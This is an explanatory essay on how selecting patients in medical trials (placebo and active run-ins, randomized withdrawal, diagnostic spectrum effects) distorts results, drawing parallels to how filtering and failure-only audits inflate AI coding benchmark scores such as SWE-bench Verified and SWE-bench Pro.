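Some conditions, such as depression, often improve without an effective drug. Patients also tend to join a trial when they feel worst, so regression to the mean leaves little further improvement for a drug to produce. A placebo run-in identifies in advance some of the patients who would improve without the drug.

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of pindolol, a drug added to the antidepressant fluoxetine. For a week, all 132 eligible patients took placebos in place of both drugs. The investigators then excluded 19 patients whose depression scores had fallen sharply. Two more withdrew, and the investigators randomized the remaining 111. Of the 55 patients who took fluoxetine and pindolol, 41 (75%) responded, compared with 33 of the 56 (59%) who took fluoxetine and a placebo. The difference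 was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

If the 19 excluded patients were put back, half in each group, and all counted as responders, the response rates would rise to 78% and 65%, the difference would shrink from about 16 points to 13, and the p-value would rise to 0.09. So the run-in may have determined whether the trial counted as a success. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues nevertheless consider this use of a run-in harmless, because the response rate in ordinary practice, where some patients will be placebo responders, is unlikely to be lower than the reported 75%. Their argument supports the reported response rate, but pindolol's contribution is the difference between the groups, which the run-in made somewhat larger.

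### Keeping patients who respond to the drug

A run-in on the drug itself is the medical design most like screening items with the tested model. A trial of tacrine, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, started with 632 patients. Over six weeks, each patient took a placebo, a low dose and a high dose in random order. After the patients had spent two weeks back on placebo, the investigators randomized only the 215 (34%) who had improved by at least four points on a standard dementia scale while taking tacrine. These patients got either their best dose or a placebo for another six weeks.

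At the end, the tacrine group averaged 30.3 on the scale's cognitive part and the placebo group averaged 32.7, where lower is better. This gap was very unlikely to be due to chance. But the investigators found no significant difference on a second cognitive test or in the physicians' overall assessments. If the 66% of patients left out would have gained nothing, the average benefit across all 632 patients would be about 0.8 points instead of 2.4.

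Even that figure is uncertain, and Pablos-Méndez and colleagues knew of no published method for correcting such a result. The run-in also removed patients with signs of liver trouble, and nobody knows whether they would have responded better or worse than the rest. If a drug helps and harms the same people, excluding patients based on one effect also changes the estimate of the other, in a direction that is hard to predict. The run-in can also affect the patients who remain in the trial. Those who switched from tacrine to placebo declined to below their starting level, so part of the 2.4 points may be an after-effect of stopping the drug.

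A doctor can't use this filter in advance either, because the only way to learn whether a patient responds to tacrine is to prescribe it. The FDA accepts that such designs can show that a drug works in some people without giving doctors a way to identify those people beforehand. In terms of AI claims, a drug run-in supports the existence claim well but the rate claim poorly.

### Harms that happen before the trial begins

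An active run-in can also remove patients who can't tolerate the drug, so the trial's main results omit some of the drug's harms. Carvedilol treats heart failure but can worsen it when patients first take it. In a large American trial, 1,197 eligible patients tried carvedilol before randomization, and 103 (8.6%) were not randomized. Of those 103, 67 left because of adverse events (bad medical events, whether or not the drug caused them), including seven who died.

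In the randomized phase, 5.7% of patients on carvedilol stopped because of adverse reactions, compared with 7.8% on placebo. When Pablos-Méndez and colleagues added the 60 non-fatal adverse events from the run-in and attributed them all to the drug, carvedilol had the higher rate, with 5.1 events per 1,000 patient-weeks compared with 2.8 on placebo. The truth is probably between these two results. Everyone took carvedilol during the run-in, so there was no control group to show how many of these very ill patients would have got worse anyway.

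The exclusion had much less effect on the estimated benefit. In the randomized phase, 3.2% of the carvedilol group died, against 7.8% on placebo, and mortality was still lower with carvedilol when the investigators counted all seven run-in deaths against it. The same small exclusion could reverse one finding and barely change another because harm was rare among the patients who stayed and common among those who left. An evaluator who discards the 5% of runs in which an AI agent crashed or did damage may similarly report a reasonably accurate success rate but a badly misleading failure record.

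A smaller trial in Australia and New Zealand showed the same pattern. In its randomized phase, 14.5% of the carvedilol group withdrew because of adverse effects. Including adverse effects from the run-in raised that figure to 24.4%, compared with 6.3% on placebo.

Later trials have used both active and placebo run-ins. PARADIGM-HF, a trial of another heart failure drug, gave every patient the drug for four to six weeks and randomized only those who tolerated it. *Paradigm-HF*, a critical commentary, warns doctors to expect more intolerance in their own patients than the trial reported. A trial of zibotentan, a drug for a type of angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart), used a placebo run-in because it aimed to measure safety and adherence. *Rationale and design of the Medical Research Council's Precision Medicine with Zibotentan* explains that an active run-in would have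 removed the patients who couldn't tolerate the drug.

### Randomized withdrawal

Pain researchers often use a design called enriched enrollment with randomized withdrawal. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual steps. Every patient first takes the drug for several weeks in an open-label phase, in which patients and doctors know what it is. The investigators then select the patients who tolerated the drug and whose pain fell by, say, 30% or more. They randomize these patients to continue the drug or switch to a placebo, without telling them which. If the drug works, pain should return in the placebo group and stay low in the other.

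A randomized withdrawal trial can need very few patients. Nifedipine became the first drug the FDA approved for vasospastic angina, in which spasms narrow the heart's arteries, after a trial of this kind with 28 patients who were already taking it. Five of the 15 who switched to placebo had to leave the trial early because severe angina returned, compared with none of the 13 who stayed on the drug. The design is also easier to justify for painful or dangerous conditions, because patients spend little time on placebo and can leave as soon as their symptoms return.

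A withdrawal trial compares continuing a drug with stopping it among people who seemed to do well on it, whereas a new patient wants to know what happens if they start. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues cite a trial of digoxin, an old heart failure drug, in which patients who stopped were 5.9 times as likely to get worse as those who continued. This means that continuing cut the risk by about 83%. In a trial of starting digoxin, the drug cut hospital admissions for heart failure by 28% and did not improve survival. The outcomes aren't identical, so the design may not explain the whole difference, but a doctor who applied the 83% figure to a new patient would expect far too much benefit.

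Withdrawal can even make a useless drug look effective. If patients become dependent on the drug in the open-label phase, those who switch to placebo suffer withdrawal symptoms, and those who stay on it look better by comparison (Lehert, 2026, *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials*). Dworkin and colleagues point out that patients may also notice that the familiar side effects have gone and guess that they are now on placebo. And since patients who had bad reactions have already left, the randomized phase can show fewer harms than the drug causes.

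Lehert also pooled 36 such trials, which kept about 62% of their patients on average after the open-label phase. On a common scale where lower is better, patients started at 7.9 and ended that phase at 3.1. After randomization, scores rose to 4.1 in the patients who stayed on the drug and to 6.1 in the control group. The randomized groups therefore ended 2.0 units apart, less than half the 4.7-unit improvement in the open-label phase. Some of the drug's effect may have lingered in the control group, so 2.0 could underestimate it. Still, much of the open-label improvement probably came from expectation, natural recovery and regression to the mean, which the control group shared.

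The difference between drug and control was not significantly related to how many patients a trial had kept. This is mildly reassuring, but 36 trials are too few to rule out a sizeable relationship, and Lehert did not try to establish whether the results hold for patients outside the trials.

The best defence of the randomized withdrawal design is that it resembles what doctors do. As Dworkin and colleagues note, the patients who reach randomization are the ones who would stay on the drug in ordinary practice. The trial tests what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether a patient who seems to be doing well on a painkiller should keep taking it.

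### A run-in that matched practice

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a clear case of selection making a trial more useful. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave drugs to heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats, because such patients were more likely to die suddenly. They then recorded the patient's heartbeat again and continued the drug long term if the extra beats had largely gone, although nobody had shown that this saved lives.

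The CAST investigators copied the routine. They tested drugs on each patient and randomized only the patients in whom a drug suppressed the extra beats by at least 70%, giving them either that drug or a placebo. The two main drugs more than doubled mortality, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial early.

Without the run-in, defenders of the treatment could have argued that the drugs suppressed too few of the extra beats, which is how critics had dismissed earlier trials that found no benefit. In CAST the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in the patients who should have gained the most, so a bad result was very hard to explain away. Failure on a sample selected for success is strong evidence against a claim, and this also applies when an AI system does badly on items its developer picked.

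Like carvedilol's run-in, CAST's open run-in had no control group, so when some patients died during it, the investigators couldn't tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths. A follow-up trial, CAST II, compared the drug ethmosin with a placebo in its screening phase as well as in the main trial. During the screening phase, nineteen patients died on ethmosin and one on placebo.

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues conclude from CAST that whether a run-in helps or hurts depends on how well the randomized patients match the patients doctors will treat. CAST randomized the people who would have stayed on the drugs in real life. The tacrine trial randomized only a third of its patients, but a doctor starting treatment also sees patients like the other two thirds. By this standard, the software company's 80% would be a fair guide for a customer whose staff already screen fault reports by the same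 rule, but a poor one for a customer who sends in every report.

### The control group inside the selected sample

Every trial described here, including those with the most aggressive filters, kept a randomized control group among the patients it selected. If a run-in favours people who would have recovered anyway, it does so in both groups, so the difference between the groups is still a valid estimate of the treatment's effect on the selected patients. That estimate may not hold for everyone else.

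The FDA gives two examples of what can go wrong without that control. In the first, the makers of captopril took patients whose severe high blood pressure had not come down on a standard three-drug combination and randomized them to either captopril or the same combination. After eight weeks, 55% of the captopril group had responded, but so had 23% of the patients who stayed on the combination. If everyone had simply been switched to captopril, the full 55% response rate would have appeared to be the drug's effect.

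In the other case, none of the apparent effect came from switching drugs. Researchers took arthritis patients for whom the painkiller celecoxib had not worked and randomized them to a rival drug, rofecoxib, or to celecoxib again. Pain improved quickly and considerably in both groups, with no difference between them. Without the celecoxib group, the researchers would have concluded that rofecoxib helps people whom celecoxib can't. Rerunning the software company's old prompt on its past failures guards against the same mistake.

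A benchmark score usually has no control group. It is like the 75% response rate in the pindolol trial without the 59% rate on the comparison treatment. Running a second system on the same kept items provides a comparison, but only for those items. The company's 80% has no comparison score to subtract from it, so it still includes whatever the filter added.

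## How far patient selection has changed medical results

The corrections for aspirin and tacrine relied on guesses about the patients the investigators left out. For similar drugs, researchers can also compare trials that selected their patients with trials that didn't. Most such comparisons found smaller differences than critics of run-ins feared, although many could not have detected a moderate difference.

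### Heart drugs

*Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*, by Murphy and colleagues, is the largest comparison. It covers 177 trials of drugs that lower blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, with 668,901 patients. Of these, 66 trials had a run-in and 111 did not. Murphy and colleagues matched trials of the same class of drug, scoring each possible match on how similar the patients, comparison treatments and outcomes were. The main result, on cardiovascular events, came from 32 run-in trials and the 76 best-matched trials without a run-in.

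The relative risk was 0.83 in the trials with a run-in (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.87) and 0.88 in those without (0.84 to 0.91). The ratio of the first to the second was 0.95 (0.90 to 1.01), where a figure below 1 means the drugs looked better after a run-in. The interval includes 1, so the difference was not statistically significant. For deaths from any cause, the ratio was 0.97 (0.91 to 1.03).

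That interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect. If a trial without a run-in found a relative risk of 0.88, or 12% fewer events, adding a run-in would change this to about 0.79, or 21% fewer events, at the low end of the interval and to 11% fewer at the high end. Murphy and colleagues argue that any remaining difference is too small to matter for treatment guidelines. This is reasonable for the choice between treating and not treating, but a patient weighing side effects might care whether the benefit is 12% or 21%.

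Selection alone probably didn't have that much effect, though. The typical run-in removed only 12 to 14% of patients. If 13% of patients would have gained nothing from the drug, including them would move the relative risk from 0.83 to 0.83 × 0.87 + 0.13 = 0.85. The ratio of the two relative risks is about 0.97, which is well inside the interval. So the study would probably have found no significant difference even if none of the excluded patients would have benefited. The observed gap is somewhat larger than this calculation predicts, which suggests that chance or other differences between the trials contributed.

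Investigators choose whether to use a run-in, and the trials that used one also differed in other ways. They were nearly twice as large, and their patients were about four years older. Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The result also depended on the method. A simple regression gave a barely significant ratio of 0.94 (0.90 to 0.99), but it was no longer significant after adjustment for age, sex, trial size and a few other features.

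The run-ins may not have selected patients very strongly either. Trials with run-ins lost about as many patients to follow-up as trials without them, although keeping patients is one of the main reasons to use a run-in. Of the 66 run-ins, 42 used only a placebo, so they could select patients who took their pills but not patients who responded to the drug.

### Diabetes drugs

*Application and impact of run-in studies* (Fralick, Avorn and colleagues, 2018) made a similar comparison for four closely related diabetes drugs, using 88 trials with a run-in and 18 without. Haemoglobin A1c, a percentage that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, fell by 0.70 points in the trials with a run-in and by 0.76 in those without (p = 0.27), so the less selected patients did slightly better, if anything. Serious adverse events affected 4% of patients in the trials with a run-in and 3% in the others.

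These figures measure change from the start of each trial without subtracting the change in a control group, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the drug. The two sets of trials also differed in quality. Almost all the run-in trials were double-blind (neither patients nor doctors knew who got the drug), compared with a third of the others.

About three quarters of the run-ins used a placebo, and those that used a drug mostly used metformin, an older treatment, rather than the drug being tested. The comparison therefore has little bearing on trials that screen patients with the tested drug. Fralick and colleagues make this point about PARADIGM-HF, the heart failure trial with an active run-in. In that trial, 1,138 of the 10,513 patients who entered the run-in (11%) left because of adverse events.

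### Keeping the patients who would have failed

A trial that applies a run-in test but keeps the patients who fail it avoids the matching problem, because all the patients have the same investigators and the same drug. The lovastatin trial did this, and the patients who failed still got about 82% of the cholesterol reduction that the others got. The pessimistic correction for the aspirin study assumed that such patients get no benefit.

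Patients who skip pills during the treatment itself can lose far more. *The effect of poor compliance and treatment side effects on sample size* reports another cholesterol trial in which patients who didn't comply with treatment had only 35.2% of the reduction seen in those who did. A likely reason for the contrast is that pill-taking over a few early weeks only roughly predicts pill-taking later, though the drugs and definitions may also differ.

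Failing a run-in can also depend on things other than the patient. In a trial of calcium and vitamin D that *Randomized controlled trials* analysed, 2% of the men failed the run-in at one of the 11 study centres and 24% failed at another. Large differences between centres remained after adjustment for the men's characteristics, so staff at some centres may have been better at keeping people involved. A filter like this removes many patients who would have done well. Similarly, the software company might discard fault reports because a careless clerk had filed them badly, which might have little to do with whether the system could fix the faults.

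### Antipsychotics in dementia

*Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* (Hulshof, Zuidema and colleagues, 2019) expresses more concern about run-ins. It pools 35 placebo-controlled trials of antipsychotic drugs for symptoms such as agitation and psychosis, 29 of which had a run-in. In the table below, the benefit is in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine different symptom scales, and the other rows are odds ratios against placebo.

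| Outcome | With run-in (95% interval) | Without run-in (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in symptoms | 0.170 (0.112 to 0.227) | 0.142 (−0.047 to 0.331) |
| Sleepiness | 2.8 (2.3 to 3.5) | 3.5 (1.2 to 10.7) |
| Movement problems | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.2) | 2.0 (1.3 to 3.1) |
| Death | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) | 1.6 (0.7 to 3.4) |

Every row favours the drugs a little more when there was a run-in, and Hulshof and colleagues conclude that run-ins may have exaggerated the drugs' benefits and, especially, hidden some of their risks. The evidence for this is thin, because only four of the trials without a run-in had usable data on symptoms, and in every row the interval for trials without a run-in contains the whole interval for trials with one. The pattern reversed for the older antipsychotics, which showed less benefit and more sleepiness in trials with a run-in, but very few trials of these drugs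 lacked one.

Earlier reviews of psychiatric drugs also disagree. Hulshof and colleagues cite one in which antidepressants for children had an effect of 0.26 standard deviations in trials with a run-in and 0.17 in trials without. Other reviews they cite found no greater benefit with run-ins for antidepressants in major depression, benzodiazepines in anxiety, or naltrexone in alcohol addiction.

### Opioids for chronic pain

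Randomized withdrawal trials select patients by their response to the drug itself, so they should be more likely to show an effect of selection. Researchers have compared them with conventional trials of opioids several times and found conflicting results.

*A comparison between enriched and nonenriched enrollment randomized withdrawal trials of opioids* (Furlan, Chaparro and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 62 trials in chronic pain not caused by cancer. It found no difference between enriched and other trials in the drugs' effect on pain (p = 0.6) or on patients' ability to function (p = 0.3). But the enriched trials missed clinically relevant increases in nausea, vomiting, sleepiness and dizziness that the others detected, probably because patients who felt ill on the drug had already left. DARE's independent appraisal, published under the same title (2012), advised caution because only a small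 proportion of the 62 trials were enriched.

*Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia*, a newer review by Froentjes, Barrington and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger gap. It covers osteoarthritis and chronic low back pain, and its main outcome was roughly the share of patients whose pain fell by at least 30%. In nine conventional trials lasting 12 weeks or more, patients on opioids were 0.91 times as likely as controls to get that much relief (0.73 to 1.14), which suggests no benefit. In nine enriched trials of similar length, they were 1.29 times as likely (1.22 to 1.37). A difference this large between the two designs would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.003).

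But this gap can't be attributed to selection alone, because withdrawal symptoms, heightened sensitivity to pain after weeks of opioid use, and patients' guesses that they had been taken off the drug could also have favoured opioids in the enriched trials. Froentjes and colleagues chose this comparison after planning the review, and results varied widely among the long conventional trials.

Trial length may explain part of the conflict between the two reviews. All but one of the trials in Furlan and colleagues' review lasted less than 16 weeks. In the conventional trials of up to four weeks in Froentjes and colleagues' review, patients on opioids were 1.42 times as likely as controls to get relief, a larger benefit than in the long enriched trials. A review of mostly shorter trials could therefore find little difference between conventional and enriched designs.

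Another check is to remove enriched trials, whose design favours the drug, from an existing analysis. *Does opioid therapy enhance quality of life* (Kraft, Backmund and colleagues, 2023) did this for patients' scores on a standard health questionnaire. Opioids' advantage on the physical score fell only slightly, from 1.82 to 1.75 points. Their advantage on the mental score fell from 0.65 to 0.07 points, but neither of those two figures was distinguishable from zero, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of selection.

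The choice of design can also distort comparisons between drugs. Froentjes and colleagues found that 10 of 37 otherwise eligible opioid trials were enriched, while none of 49 trials of paracetamol or anti-inflammatory gels and creams were. A reader comparing the published results of these painkillers would therefore be comparing drugs tested on patients who were selected in different ways.

### Diagnostic tests and the spectrum effect

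All the trials discussed so far had a comparison group. Studies of diagnostic tests are closer to AI benchmarks, because they report how often the test was right without subtracting a control group's result. Researchers run the test on people whose true condition they establish in some other way. They then report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative.

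In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that the share of sick people a test detects and the share of people without the disease it correctly clears both depend on whom the researchers choose to test. This is known as the spectrum effect. Suppose a blood test detects 90% of severe cases of a disease but only 70% of mild ones, and correctly clears 90% of healthy volunteers but only 80% of people with similar symptoms from another illness.

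Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a study of severe cases and healthy volunteers, but only 80% for each in a clinic where half the cases are mild and all the patients without the disease have similar symptoms from something else. For every 100 people with the disease and 100 without it, there would be 20 errors in the study and 40 in the clinic, although the test and the grading are the same.

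Researchers often combine sensitivity and specificity into a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio is (0.9 / 0.1) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 81 for the study and 16 for the clinic. The study's result is therefore about five times too high on this scale, which sounds worse than a drop from 90% to 80% but describes the same change.

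Lijmer and colleagues (1999) measured such distortions by comparing differently designed studies of the same test. Studies that recruited people known to have the disease and a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) did the same with 31 other meta-analyses, covering 487 studies. The table below gives some of their estimates, and its last column converts each one into the score that a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would appear to have if both figures changed equally.

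| How the study chose its patients | Diagnostic odds ratio relative to standard design (95% interval) | Apparent score of an 80% test |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 90% |
| Other separate groups of cases and controls | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4) | 81% |
| Some eligible patients skipped (not consecutive) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 83% |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 74% |

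The largest estimate is the least certain, because only five studies used that design. They came from two meta-analyses that disagreed. The distortion was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Still, the second row suggests that recruiting cases and controls separately does little harm by itself, and that the distortion comes from choosing extreme cases and controls.

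Selecting patients by referral made diagnostic tests look less accurate. Rutjes and colleagues suspect that doctors send patients who obviously have the disease straight to treatment and never test those who obviously don't, which leaves the doubtful cases to be tested. Benchmark builders similarly make their tests harder when they drop questions that most models get right.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that the odds ratio can miss a distortion completely if sensitivity rises while specificity falls. An estimate near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a selection rule is harmless.

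*Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reviews studies of a blood marker for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It measures accuracy as the probability that the marker ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random person without it. This was 0.90 in studies that included healthy people among the controls and 0.85 in studies where every control had a similar inflammatory reaction without infection. The review didn't test whether chance could explain the difference.

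By contrast, *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change in accuracy after excluding the four of its nine studies that had added controls not suspected of having the disease. Specificity in the remaining studies was still 99%. When a test gives almost no false positives among patients suspected of having the disease, adding easier controls can raise its specificity very little. Sensitivity was much less certain, at 80% with an interval from 59% to 92%.

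### Images that a medical AI won't grade

Developers of medical AI often use the same study designs. *Diagnosis of temporomandibular disorders using artificial intelligence technologies*, a review of systems that diagnose jaw disorders, rated 6 of 17 studies as having a high risk of bias from patient selection because they had recruited cases and controls separately. The reviewers were not very concerned about applicability because the studies had matched the two groups. Matching can make the groups similar in traits such as age or sex, but it doesn't add back the mild and ambiguous cases that a clinic would see.

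Selection can also happen after recruitment, when a medical AI system or its developers reject an image as too poor to grade. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied clinics in Thailand that had started using a Google system to look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses took of patients' eyes, partly because many clinics had no room they could darken properly. Patients whose images were rejected could have to travel to see a specialist elsewhere.

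Refusing to judge a blurred image is sensible and probably safer than guessing, but an accuracy figure that counts only the images the system accepted can differ from the accuracy of the whole screening programme. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on gradable images, but can't grade the images of 20% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. If the clinic refers all of those patients to a specialist, the programme's sensitivity rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 92%, and its specificity falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

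If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the clinic would send 252 people without it to a specialist, only 72 of them because of the system's own false alarms. A health service that planned its specialist appointments around the published 90% would have far too few.

The true effect could be larger, because image quality is probably related to the patient's health. Cataracts, for instance, are common in older people with diabetes and can blur a photograph of the retina. Patients whose eyes are hard to photograph may therefore be more likely to need treatment, and if the clinic sends them home instead of referring them, the programme's sensitivity also falls. Researchers have little data on the average size of these effects. Rutjes and colleagues wanted to estimate it for diagnostic tests in general, but fewer than half of their 487 studies gave any information on uninterpretable results.

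### How much reassurance this offers

The run-in comparisons are good evidence that a mild filter, only loosely linked to the outcome, barely distorts an estimate of benefit. They are weaker evidence about harms, because a placebo run-in can't remove patients who react badly to the drug. The enriched opioid trials did remove such patients, and Furlan and colleagues found that the difference in results was in side effects.

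The software company's filter removed 60% of the pool, compared with 13% for the typical run-in among the heart trials. If success rates on kept and excluded items differed by 40 points, removing 13% would inflate the score by about 5 points and removing 60% would inflate it by 24. The company also has no control group to offset any of this inflation, so the warning from the studies of severe cases and healthy volunteers is more relevant to its customers than the reassurance from the heart trials.

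## Dropping items that are flawed or hard to grade

Benchmark builders throw out tasks they can't grade fairly, much as the eye-screening system in Thailand rejected blurred photographs. But vague and awkward tasks are common in real work, and they are often harder. A filter meant to remove bad questions can therefore remove difficult ones too, and removing either kind raises the score.

### How OpenAI filtered SWE-bench

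SWE-bench is a set of coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem (an "issue") that a developer fixed. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own repair, called a patch. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the original fix and doesn't break anything that worked before. The system never sees those tests.

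Some tasks are nearly impossible under these rules. In one, a user complained that a setting in a machine-learning library did nothing. The developers decided to add a warning that the setting was obsolete. The test accepts only their exact wording, which they settled in a discussion that the AI system can't read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company and the benchmark's creators tried to remove such tasks. They recruited 93 Python developers and had three of them review each of 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. The reviewers rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid repairs. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major flaw.

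This rule eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions, with some overlap. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 that remained, taking as many as it could of those needing more than an hour's work and choosing the rest at random.

A filter that drops a task when any one reviewer flags it can remove many sound tasks. If each of three reviewers wrongly flagged a sound task 20% of the time, independently of the others, the filter would remove 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the sound tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably "overzealous", but wanted to be confident that the remaining tasks were feasible.

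GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench with the best available set-up and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Those scores are now outdated, but the filter that roughly doubled GPT-4o's score is still worth studying because OpenAI published the reviewers' ratings of every task.

### Impossible tasks or merely harder ones

OpenAI checked whether it had simply made the benchmark easier, using the reviewers' estimates of how long each task would take an experienced developer. Scores rose within the time bands, most clearly for tasks of under 15 minutes and of 15 minutes to an hour. A shift towards quick tasks alone would have left the scores within each band unchanged. OpenAI reads the rise as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks from every band rather than difficult ones.

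Tasks of more than an hour made up 22% of the pool but only 9% of the final set, even though OpenAI kept every long task it could. By these figures, about 12% of the long tasks passed the filter, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. This shift is too small to explain why GPT-4o's score doubled. Even if GPT-4o could solve none of the long tasks, having fewer of them would have raised its score only from 16% to about 19%. A shift between the two shorter bands could have raised it somewhat further.

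The comparison within bands rules out the explanation that the whole rise came from a change in the mix of short and long tasks. It can't rule out that the filter favoured easier tasks within each band. OpenAI had told the reviewers to estimate the time as if the task had no problems, so their estimates leave out the effort of working out what a vague issue means. Two tasks in the same band can therefore differ in how clearly the issue is written. The filter selects for clearly written issues because they are fairer to grade, but they are also easier to fix.

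The weighted average of kept and excluded items allows a rough check. The filter let through 31.7% of the tasks. If all the others had been impossible, removing them would have roughly tripled GPT-4o's score, to 16 / 0.317 = 50%. Since the score only doubled, GPT-4o must have solved some of the removed tasks:

0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × x = 16%, so x ≈ 8%

This means that GPT-4o solved about one in twelve of the removed tasks and one in three of the kept ones. We'd expect that 8% average if a quarter of the removed tasks were as sound and as easy as the kept ones and the rest were impossible. We'd also expect it if all of them were possible but much harder, so we can't use the calculation to distinguish the two cases.

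Its inputs are also uncertain. The 16% was an earlier result on the whole of SWE-bench, while the 33.2% came from a single run on a sample that favoured long tasks. The test set-up had probably changed too. The original sometimes failed correct patches because the surrounding software hadn't installed properly, so OpenAI and the benchmark's creators built a more reliable one for the new release. If the new set-up alone would have raised the score on the full benchmark from 16% to 20%, the removed tasks would average about 14%.

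### Auditing only the failures

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

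In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One test, for instance, looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't mention. One task came from a fix for three separate issues. The AI system was given only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

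In an earlier audit, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. They estimated that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed, well below the 16% that OpenAI's 82 tasks alone make up, even though they judged the tasks harshly to get an upper bound. Evidently even careful reviewers disagree a lot about what counts as a flaw, which is another reason to worry about a filter that lets any one of three reviewers remove a task.

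Both audits examined only tasks that models had failed. A faulty test can fail a correct patch or pass an incorrect one, and reviewers who look only at failures will find the first kind of error but never the second. If they then drop the flawed tasks, the score will almost always go up. This is selection by outcome, even though every individual judgement may be correct.

A system that scores about 81% has solved about 405 of the 500 tasks. Dropping the 82 flawed tasks would raise its score to 97% (405/418) if it had failed all of them, but it probably solved some. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning included information memorized from the project's later release notes. If the system had solved 31 of the 82, its new score would be 89% (374/418).

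OpenAI didn't publish a corrected score of this kind. It wanted to know why progress had stalled, and examining failures was the right way to find out. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful and stopped reporting results on it.

### What happens when someone checks the passes

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI patches that pass a benchmark's tests are good enough to accept. It asked four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches by five AI models for 95 tasks from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

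To measure that inconsistency, METR had mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Even as a share of this human baseline, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their automatic score.

Only some of the 24 points are wrong answers. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they didn't fix the fault or broke something else. Unlike human contributors, the models also couldn't revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems. But some patches that passed were plainly wrong, and an audit of only the failures would have missed them.

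METR also had maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that most of the often-failed tasks had unfair tests, but the sample is small (the true share could be as high as 19%), and the two groups answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, whereas METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had actually rejected one. A model can fail an unfair test with a patch that was wrong anyway, which is another reason not to count a flawed task as one the system would otherwise have solved.

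### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Top scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

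In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%).

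This audit was better than the one in February. It also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The engineers formed a first opinion from the task, the tests and the original fix before they saw any model's attempt. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the count left out any flaws the filter missed. Without some unflagged tasks for comparison, there was also no way to tell how often the engineers would call a sound task broken.

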